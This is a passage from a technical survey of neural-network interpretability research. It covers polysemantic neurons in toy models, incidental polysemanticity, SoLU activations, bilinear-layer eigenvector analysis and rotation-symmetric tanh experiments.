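Rotations now change the function, so the neurons form a privileged basis and an analyst can read W directly. To see what training does with it, Elhage and colleagues used ten features and five neurons, with each feature 75% as important as the one before. They trained 1,000 networks for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss. The results depended on how often each feature was active:

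| Chance that a feature is active | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The monosemantic neurons in the second row represent the three most important features. The other two neurons jointly represent the next three in a kind of binary code, with directions along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After the ReLU, the (1, 1) feature switches on both neurons, the (1, −1) feature only the first, and the (−1, 1) feature only the second. To read out the (1, 1) feature, the network can add the two neurons' activations and subtract 1, which gives 1 when both are at 1 and 0 when only one is.

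In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, one for each feature. No neuron represents only one feature, but the code is still aligned with the neuron axes because each feature corresponds to a set of neurons rather than an arbitrary direction.

These were the best of 1,000 attempts in a tiny network, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the pattern would generalise. Marius Hobbhahn independently replicated the results.

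### A ReLU that does nothing

The hidden ReLU doesn't help with this task. The network only has to copy its input, and the ReLU just limits how it can store the copy. Elhage and colleagues found that if the hidden layer has a bias, training makes it positive enough to keep every neuron above zero. ReLU then leaves the values unchanged:

ReLU(Wx + c) = Wx + c.

The output bias can subtract the extra Wᵀc, which leaves the original linear network. For the pentagon with directions of length 1, a bias of 2 on each neuron is enough to keep the ReLU inputs positive, because neither coordinate falls below −1.62 for any combination of feature values between 0 and 1. The pentagon can therefore rotate freely again on this data, even though the code still contains a ReLU.

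Leaving out the bias doesn't reliably prevent this. With enough features, the network can average over many of them to produce a nearly constant positive value, which serves as a bias. This was one reason for using only five neurons. An analyst relying on the neuron axes should therefore check that the neurons switch on and off on real inputs.

For a fairer test, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, a task that requires the hidden ReLU. Each feature needs two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With six neurons and three features, the trained network used exactly this solution. With 40 neurons and 100 features, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were dense, but features shared neurons when they were sparse.

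Many of the shared neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, so it looks monosemantic to anyone who inspects only the top examples. Inspecting only the top examples is also a weakness of the image experiments by Szegedy and colleagues.

Some neurons represented two features with unequal weights. Suppose a neuron has input weights 2 and −½ for features A and B, and output weights ½ and 2. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. When B is −1, its activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. A second neuron then suppresses B's output whenever A is active, and the output ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

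### The same loss with different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that low loss doesn't determine whether a network's neurons are monosemantic. They compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix and trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons to recover them. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but those trained at low rates had many polysemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two.

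The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which filter out weak interference from other features, while the polysemantic neurons had positive biases. Starting training with biases of about −1 led to highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested. These networks still had about 64 very polysemantic neurons, which together performed a roughly linear function. This fits the previous experiment, where positive biases let the network bypass the ReLU.

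The results also held for GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, but were unclear for SoLU, an activation function designed for interpretability. On the absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss.

The loss function also matters. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a network with 50 ReLU neurons that must apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported that the network reached a lower loss than it could by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the other 50, and concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixture.

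Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the clean task with squared error, and it handled half of the features and dropped the other half. When they kept the same architecture and task but raised the errors to the fourth power, which punishes large errors more, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The neuron sharing that Elhage and colleagues saw in their absolute-value networks may therefore not carry over to other computations trained with squared error.

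### Two features on one neuron by accident

In the examples so far, neurons have become polysemantic mostly because the layer had fewer neurons than features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can also happen when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own, which they call incidental polysemanticity.

The team's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a network much like the original toy model. Its hidden layer is linear, it has no biases, and it has at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n). The training data contains only one active feature at a time. The important addition is an L1 penalty, which charges the network for the sum of the absolute values of its hidden activations. The loss is

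Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁ ].

The first term pushes each direction towards length 1, and the second penalises directions less than 90 degrees apart. Rotating all the directions together leaves these two terms unchanged but can change the L1 term. For example, the direction (1, 0) adds λ to the loss, while (0.71, 0.71), with the same length, adds 1.41λ. The L1 penalty therefore favours directions along the axes during training, even though rotating the finished network would not change the function it computes.

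While the second term is small, each entry of wᵢ changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢₖ − λ·sign(wᵢₖ).

The first part makes large entries grow faster than small ones, but the second shrinks all of them at the same speed. Entries larger than λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) in absolute value grow and smaller ones shrink. With λ = 0.001 and ‖wᵢ‖² = 0.99, the threshold is 0.1, so an entry of 0.2 grows and one of 0.05 shrinks to zero. The threshold rises as the direction approaches length 1, until only one entry is left. Each feature usually ends up on the neuron where its entry happened to be largest at the start.

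Two features have their largest entry on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the entries have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both get pushed off the neuron. If they have opposite signs, wᵢ·wⱼ is negative and the ReLU in the loss sets the penalty to zero. Nothing then separates the features, and the neuron represents one by positive values and the other by negative values. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

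n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/(4m).

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this formula fairly well. It predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a network with 256 neurons, and still about four in one with 4,096, which has 16 neurons for every feature. The expected number falls below one only with more than 16,000 neurons.

Rotating the layer doesn't fix this, because the two features still point in exactly opposite directions after any rotation. The layer has enough dimensions for all its features, so this isn't superposition. The team suggests a fix they hadn't tested, which is to copy the polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train a bit longer. They hope each copy will then take over one feature.

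No two features ever occur together in this set-up, which is its biggest weakness. If they did, a neuron with +1 for one and −1 for the other would output 0, and both features would be lost. One reader of the report predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, probably to zero, if features occurred together often enough and training lasted long enough. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect needed measuring.

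L1 penalties can also have the opposite effect. When Elhage and colleagues added one to a toy model with fewer neurons than features, it removed superposition, because the network no longer represented the less important features, which raised its loss. The same kind of penalty can thus make neurons cleaner in a layer with too few neurons for its features, but still leave accidental collisions in a layer with neurons to spare.

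### Alignment caused by noise

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. In a linear hidden layer, whether it does should depend on the type of noise. Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron has no preferred direction, so rotating the weights doesn't change the expected loss. Noise that adds either +s or −s to each neuron separately does have preferred directions. Its size along any one neuron's axis is always s, but along the diagonal between two axes it is either zero or 1.41s.

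Gaussian noise is enough to align features with neurons when the hidden layer has a ReLU. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to remove Gaussian noise from small images. As they increased the noise, the neurons developed more negative biases, fewer of them were active on each image, and many specialised in edges at particular positions. If a neuron's input is far below zero, ReLU outputs zero despite the noise, so the network does best if each neuron is off most of the time and responds strongly when on. The noise has no preferred axes, so the alignment comes from the ReLU.

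Recent work treats accidental collisions as a cause of polysemanticity alongside superposition. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes them as a stable result of training that the network doesn't need for good performance. How common they are in large networks is still unknown, and nobody can yet reliably tell from a trained network why a neuron is polysemantic. In language models, some of the features that appear to overlap may be related. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), part of what researchers have attributed to superposition comes from words with several meanings. For example, a neuron may respond to both river banks and financial banks because it responds to the word "bank".

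## Activation functions designed for interpretability: SoLU and bilinear layers

Most of the work described so far interprets neurons in networks with ordinary activation functions. Researchers have also tried choosing activation functions that make the trained network easier to interpret, mainly in the MLP layers of language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Each MLP layer consists of two linear maps with an activation function between them, and adds its output to the residual stream.

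SoLU, the softmax linear unit, is designed to make features more likely to align with single neurons. A bilinear layer instead replaces the activation function with a product, so an analyst can work out what the layer computes without interpreting its neurons.

### How SoLU favours single neurons

Elhage and colleagues introduced SoLU in *Softmax Linear Units*. They started from GELU, a common choice in transformers, which is close to x·sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid turns each entry separately into a number between 0 and 1. They replaced it with softmax, which turns a whole vector into positive shares that add up to 1:

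SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The neurons now compete, because one neuron's share can grow only if the others' shares shrink. The paper gives some small examples:

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

In the first vector, (4, 0, 0, 0), one neuron gets about 95% of the share and keeps nearly all of its value. In the second, (2, 2, 2, 2), each neuron gets a quarter, so SoLU shrinks the vector to a quarter of its length, even though it started out exactly as long as the first. In the third, the two large entries keep about half of their value and the small ones almost disappear. In general, SoLU shrinks a pattern spread evenly over all k neurons of a layer by a factor of k.

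Each output of SoLU depends on every input entry, so the theorem by Godfrey and colleagues about entry-by-entry functions does not cover it. A direct check shows that SoLU allows even fewer changes of coordinates than ReLU does. Suppose SoLU(Mh) = M·SoLU(h) for every h, and let h be t times the unit vector along axis j, with t very large. SoLU leaves this h almost unchanged, so the right side is about t times column j of M. On the left side, softmax puts almost all its weight on the largest entry of that column, or splits it between tied entries. The two sides can agree only if the column has a single nonzero entry and that entry is positive.

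M can't rescale a neuron either, because the share of each entry that SoLU keeps depends on how large the entries are. SoLU keeps 95% of the 4 in (4, 0, 0, 0) but only 48% of the 1 in (1, 0, 0, 0). M can therefore only reorder neurons, so a SoLU layer fixes the sign and scale of each axis as well as its direction.

### The blinded study

Elhage and colleagues tested whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret by training pairs of language models, one with SoLU and one without. The models had 1, 16, 24, 40 or 64 layers, and the largest had about 50 billion parameters. The researchers drew 60 neurons at random from each model. Some of the paper's authors served as evaluators, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, an evaluator saw around 20 passages on which it fired strongly and had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest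 firings.

In the models with up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of that 9-point gap is also about 9 points, so the study doesn't show whether SoLU still helped at this size. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts, which take more than two minutes to recognise.

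They also explored the SoLU models informally. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron that fires on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of mixed letters and digits. In a model this small, a neuron's output weights show directly which next tokens (words or pieces of words) it makes more likely. For this neuron, those were fragments of mixed-case strings rather than English words. This is better evidence than a list of the passages that activate the neuron most, because it checks what the neuron does as well as what activates it. In larger models, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of ordinary models, but they understood many of the neurons in that layer of SoLU models.

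The evaluators saw only passages on which the neurons fired strongly, which was also a weakness of the image experiments by Szegedy and colleagues. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about this measure, at least for designs that aim to make strong activations monosemantic. The study also didn't compare the neurons with random directions, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is specific to the axes.

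Neurons in ordinary models may also be more useful than SoLU's designers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and used these neurons to trace how models compute their answers. But the neurons need not be monosemantic, since a computation can run through a few neurons that each have several other uses.

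### What LayerNorm brings back

Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm straight after SoLU. The resulting models performed like ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and trained less than 1% more slowly. The SoLU models in the blinded study all had this extra LayerNorm, though the evaluators looked at the activations before it. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models of that size, so some of the gain in interpretability may have come from the normalisation.

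But the LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does. It subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying its input by a positive number makes no difference to its output. The denominator in softmax is one such number, shared by the whole vector. It therefore cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x·exp(x)).

Some four-neuron examples show the consequence, leaving out LayerNorm's learned gain and bias:

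| Input | After SoLU | After SoLU and LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

In the SoLU activations, the pattern in the last row looks five times weaker than the one above it, but the rest of the network receives the same vector in both cases. An analyst who ranks passages by how strongly a neuron fires may never see the weaker pattern.

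SoLU still has some effect after the LayerNorm, because x·exp(x) exaggerates differences within a vector. In (4, 1, 1, 1), the first entry is four times as large as the others, and applying x·exp(x) makes it about 80 times as large. Elhage and colleagues therefore proposed that a SoLU layer has two tiers of features. In their account, features aligned with a neuron dominate whenever one of them is active, so features spread over several neurons have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active and LayerNorm scales them back up.

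They tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this description, using the neuron's activations before and after LayerNorm. Among weak activations, unrelated passages were much more common after LayerNorm. This was an informal check of one neuron by someone who knew which activations were which, so it provides little evidence about how many features SoLU hides, though the result agrees with the algebra.

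Elhage and colleagues also count the change in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. The models got worse when SoLU suppressed spread-out patterns and recovered when LayerNorm could restore them. But they had added LayerNorm to improve training, so the recovery may partly reflect better training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that constraining one layer may not remove the pressure to compress features, and gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by training it with sparse weights.

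Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, raised a more basic objection. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens:

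¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens:

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss than the monosemantic one. From this, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models, and they turned to sparse autoencoders instead. The argument depends on the loss function, since they note that both kinds of neuron may do equally well with squared error.

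### Replacing the activation function with a product

Many current language models use gated MLP layers. These multiply the input by two matrices, W and V, apply an activation function to one of the results, and then multiply the two results entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the activation function:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If wₐ and vₐ are the a-th rows of W and V, neuron a has the value (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x). The next matrix adds the neurons together with different weights. Along any chosen output direction, the result is therefore

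Σₐ cₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀBx, with B = Σₐ cₐwₐvₐᵀ,

where cₐ is the weight of neuron a in that direction. The entry Bᵢⱼ is the coefficient of the product xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, only the sum Bᵢⱼ + Bⱼᵢ matters, and the analyst can replace B with the average of B and its transpose. This makes B symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors qᵢ, which we can take to have length 1. The output becomes

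xᵀBx = Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)².

The hidden neurons no longer appear in this formula. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) turned it into a method in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. They choose an output direction, calculate B from the weights, and inspect the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. The full sum equals the layer's output exactly, and finding it requires no data. Biases can be included by adding an input entry that is always 1.

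Take a layer with a single neuron that computes x₁x₂. Its symmetric matrix has ½ in both off-diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The two squares cancel if only one input is active, and the first is larger if both are active with the same sign. The layer thus acts like an AND gate, producing an output only when both inputs are present. Each eigenvector mixes the two inputs equally, so an analyst who tried to label the eigenvectors one at a time could miss the gate.

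The right side of the equation is a bilinear layer with two neurons that computes the same function as the original one-neuron layer. A bilinear layer's function therefore constrains its neurons less than a ReLU layer's function does. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when they have the same symmetric matrix for each output.

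*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes TensorLens, a method that uses this kind of notation to express a whole ordinary transformer as a single array of numbers. Unlike the matrices of a bilinear layer, this array changes with the input.

### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues first applied the method to small classifiers of MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, each with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear readout. Each class has its own output, so the task determines the output directions. For each digit, the most important positive eigenvector looked like either a characteristic stroke or a typical example of the digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors detected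 evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In the clothing classifier, the top eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of models trained from different random starts had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and wider models generally agreed more. The analysis starts from the output classes, which are the same in every run, so this agreement doesn't show that the models' hidden neurons match.

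In models trained without added noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used this pattern to build an overlay that covered only edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of images. The overlay made the classifier misread digits, so the eigenvectors can predict the network's behaviour as well as produce recognisable pictures. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

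To test the method against a known answer, they used a task from an interpretability challenge. The label was "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, with light and dark reversed. A bilinear network trained on this task had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector reproduced the target image. A quadratic term suits this rule unusually well, because (q·x)² is equally large for a match and for its negative. Other researchers had needed much more effort to solve the original challenge, but the network they studied had a conventional activation function, so this method wouldn't have worked on it.

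### Eigenvectors in language models

The middle layers of a language model have no labelled outputs, so Pearce and colleagues took output directions from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories, they examined an output feature that makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely after a negation such as "not". The feature activated when an input feature for negation occurred together with one that would normally favour negative words. Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the ½ and −½ of the AND gate. The output calculated from the two corresponding eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 on only the inputs where the feature was active.

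They chose this example by hand, but also tested many features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These figures depend heavily on the sparse autoencoder. In one series, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights did not change, so how simple the layer's computation appeared depended on which output directions the analyst supplied.

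*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) argues that an eigenvector can't express a negation, and proposes a layer whose neurons explicitly compute "A and B" or "A and not B". This is true of a single eigenvector, but two with eigenvalues of opposite sign can represent something close to "A and not B", since (q₁·x)² − (q₂·x)² is large when the first pattern is present and the second is not. Most neurons in the logical layer still had polysemantic inputs, and knowing that a neuron computes "A and not B" is of limited use if A and B each have several meanings.

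Bilinear layers reduced performance less than SoLU did without LayerNorm. Pearce and colleagues compared them with SwiGLU, a gated layer common in current language models, in a six-layer model. With the same amount of data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.321 for SwiGLU. The SwiGLU version needed 6% less training to reach the bilinear version's loss. With the same training time, the losses differed by 0.001. They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually making its activation function linear during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change.

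In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) tested models with about 500 million parameters and found that bilinear MLP layers and SwiGLU performed about equally well. Also replacing the softmax in the attention layers with a product required about 4% more data. This attention variant did much worse in smaller models, possibly because their settings were tuned for ordinary attention. Riggs estimates that the variant is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. All of these models are much smaller than leading language models.

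### Several bilinear layers in a row

One bilinear layer computes a quadratic function of its input, so two stacked layers can produce fourth powers and L layers can produce powers up to 2^L. The last layer's eigenvectors then describe that layer's inputs, which are complicated functions of the image, so an analyst can't simply display the eigenvectors as pictures.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) studied a three-layer network trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They ranked the directions in each hidden space by their contribution to the whole network. The network's accuracy, about 85%, did not fall when they removed about 70% of these directions. By a measure of how many dimensions matter, their method left between 2 and 13 in each space, compared with 83 to 229 for an ordinary decomposition. In the first two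 bilinear layers, products with the constant input made up about 90% of the weights' total size, which made these layers nearly linear. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, and the results looked like digits.

This depended on the network being nearly linear in its early layers, which may not be true of a larger model. Bilinear networks with one to four layers were also 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. A purely linear model reached only 23% accuracy.

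Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared whole functions instead of choosing hidden directions. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two networks' coefficients after removing differences that don't affect the output. They trained an SVHN classifier with a backdoor that makes it read any digit as a 9 when the image contains a small black diamond. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, but accuracy on normal images did not reveal it. They scored how sharply different measures separated versions of the network from before and after the backdoor. The score was 0.24 for tensor similarity, 0.43 when they restricted it to the output for 9, and 0.09 for a comparison of outputs on normal images. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but this requires knowing the trigger in advance.

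### What the eigenvectors take for granted

The eigenvectors depend on the inner product used for the input space (a rule for measuring lengths and angles), though not on the hidden neurons. In the x₁x₂ example, an earlier linear layer could make the second input ten times larger, and the bilinear layer could divide by ten to compensate. The function would be the same, but the eigenvectors would split it into squares of x₁ + 10x₂ and x₁ − 10x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Rotating the inputs just rotates the eigenvectors, but stretching the inputs gives a different decomposition, in which only the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues are guaranteed to stay the same.

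This freedom exists even in the digit classifiers, because a linear embedding comes before the bilinear layer. The 2025 method of Dooms and colleagues deals with it by first moving all stretching and shearing out of the embedding and into the layers above, so that the first hidden space takes its lengths and angles from the image. In a transformer, normalisation supplies one possible inner product, but the eigenvectors still depend on whether the analyst multiplies the normalisation's learned gains into W and V. Tensor similarity also requires choosing an inner product, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the one that corresponds to Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction. Under any suitable choice, a score of exactly 1 means that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but how far a score falls below 1 depends on the inner product used.

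Even with a fixed inner product, eigenvectors are unique, apart from their sign, only if their eigenvalues differ. Take the five feature directions of the pentagon in the toy model, each with length 1, and an output that adds up the squares of the input's projections onto them:

Σᵢ(wᵢ·x)² = 2.5‖x‖².

Both eigenvalues are 2.5, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. The output does not depend on direction, so nobody could recover the pentagon from it. Nearly equal eigenvalues also make the eigenvectors unstable. If they are 1.01 and 1, adding 0.01 to each off-diagonal entry of B turns the eigenvectors by about 32 degrees. A small difference between two training runs could therefore change the pictures an analyst sees while barely affecting the function.

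The eigenvectors are also restricted to being orthogonal, so they cannot match all the features of a layer in superposition. Pearce and colleagues say that the eigenvectors are not guaranteed to be monosemantic, and expect the problem to be worst when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest decomposing the weights into a longer list of directions that need not be orthogonal.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to the activations of ordinary language models, including Qwen 3.5. Their autoencoder learns a list of symmetric matrices, rather than directions, to describe the products of all pairs of entries of an activation vector x. Each matrix responds to x through a quadratic form. The eigenvectors of one matrix can span several dimensions, which suits concepts that don't lie along a single line. One matrix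 responded to years, for example. Since x and −x give the same products, the method can't distinguish a direction from its opposite. Versions trained with different constraints on the matrices learned different lists, but the lists covered the same subspace of the inputs.

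## Replacing elementwise tanh with a rotation-symmetric version

SoLU strengthens a layer's preference for its neuron axes. Another way to find out what the axes do is to train a network without them. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared networks that differed only in which of two versions of tanh they used:

elementwise: f(x) = (tanh x₁, tanh x₂, …, tanh xₙ)

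isotropic: f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

The isotropic version (meaning "the same in every direction") rescales a vector by a factor that depends only on its length, so it commutes with every rotation.

The two functions give the same output for vectors on an axis, so both turn (3, 0) into (0.995, 0), but they differ elsewhere. The elementwise version turns (3, 1) into (0.995, 0.762), which rotates the vector from 18 to 37 degrees away from the first axis. The isotropic version turns it into (0.945, 0.315), which is still at 18 degrees. A difference between the trained networks should therefore come from the elementwise version's dependence on the axes.

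The two versions aren't perfectly matched, though. For a vector with 18 entries of 0.5, elementwise tanh reduces the length from 2.12 to 1.96, while the isotropic version reduces it to 0.97 because it applies tanh to the vector's total length, which keeps the output from ever being longer than 1. The isotropic version is therefore the stronger nonlinearity for inputs spread over many neurons, which could explain some of the differences between the networks.

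### Moving the axes

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, had earlier moved the axes instead of removing them. The activation function in these experiments applies tanh along a chosen set of unit vectors b₁, b₂, …:

f(x) = Σᵢ tanh(bᵢ·x) bᵢ.

With n perpendicular vectors, this is ordinary tanh applied along rotated axes. A modified formula allows more or fewer than n directions, spaced as evenly as possible.

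The networks were autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. They were trained on MNIST digits or CIFAR photographs, with 10 or 24 neurons in the compressed layer. Bird tried to exclude every other source of axes by using Gaussian starting weights, no normalisation, and momentum gradient descent instead of Adam. The networks also had no class labels, since a separate output for each class would add its own axes.

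The Spotlight Resonance Method then looks for clusters as follows:

1. Choose two of the activation function's directions, which together span a plane.
2. Turn a unit vector, the "spotlight", through a full circle in that plane, starting from one of the two directions.
3. At each angle, count the fraction of representations close to the spotlight. A typical threshold is a cosine of 0.9, or about 26 degrees.
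4. Repeat this for every pair of directions, and compare the results with those for the directions bᵢ themselves.

If the representations cluster around the bᵢ, both curves peak at the same angles. If they cluster away from the bᵢ, the peaks fall in between, and if they are spread evenly, the curve is roughly flat.

In an MNIST network with 24 neurons, the peaks matched after training but not before. In some planes the curve rose and fell by around 90% of the images, but in many others it stayed near zero. For a network with 10 neurons, Bird repeated the measurement with random directions and with the standard coordinate axes, but only the activation function's own directions gave a regular pattern.

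Part of this result follows from algebra. If the columns of Q are the rotated axes, the activation function is Q·tanh(Qᵀx), and an ordinary tanh network can absorb Q and Qᵀ into its neighbouring weights. Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution after any rotation, and gradient descent trains the rotated network just as it trains the original. So if representations gather around the axes of ordinary tanh, they must also gather around the rotated axes when tanh is rotated. The experiment shows that they do gather, and that nothing else in the set-up draws them back to the standard axes.

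Changing the number of directions had less predictable effects. With one more direction than neurons, representations gathered between the directions in small networks (25 directions in a layer of 24 neurons) but around them in larger networks. With four times as many directions as neurons, representations gathered around the directions in one network and lay away from them in another. The activation function influences where clusters form, but knowing its directions isn't enough to predict the pattern.

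Bird also looked for neurons with recognisable meanings by comparing averages across the CIFAR classes. One direction was negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and trucks, which Bird interpreted as woodland scenes versus sky and water. Another was positive for dogs, frogs and cats and negative for aeroplanes and trucks, and Bird suggested that it detects eyes. These examples were hand-picked. Class averages also can't establish such specific labels, since pictures of dogs, frogs and cats have much in common besides eyes.

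### Removing the axes

The spotlight does not measure the lengths of the vectors, and it blurs any detail smaller than its cone. Bird therefore developed the Privileged-Plane Projective Method for the comparison with isotropic tanh. Like the spotlight, this method goes through every pair of axes. For each pair, it projects every representation onto the plane of the two axes. If the projection is longer than 0.75 times the full representation, which means the representation is within 41 degrees of the plane, the method plots the projection as a small blurred dot. It then overlays the plots for all the pairs, of which a layer of 18 neurons has 153.

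The autoencoders mapped the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image to 18, 24 or 32 numbers, applied the activation function, passed the result through up to three more hidden layers and rebuilt the image. For each set-up, the plots show five networks using elementwise tanh and five using isotropic tanh over 125 passes through the training data.

The dots in the elementwise networks gradually gathered into narrow beams, many along the axes or the diagonals between them, while those in the isotropic networks formed broad, roughly round clouds. Bird calls the first kind of representation "quantised", but "discretised" avoids confusion with rounding numbers to a few bits. The beams appeared even in the inputs to the first activation function. Tanh hadn't yet squeezed these inputs into a cube, so the beams must have come from training, as the first layer's weights adapted to the tanh that follows.

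The contrast also appeared on MNIST. On CIFAR, it became sharper in wider layers, where the elementwise networks' representations gathered more tightly around the axes. Some deeper isotropic networks formed clusters too, but mostly away from the axes.

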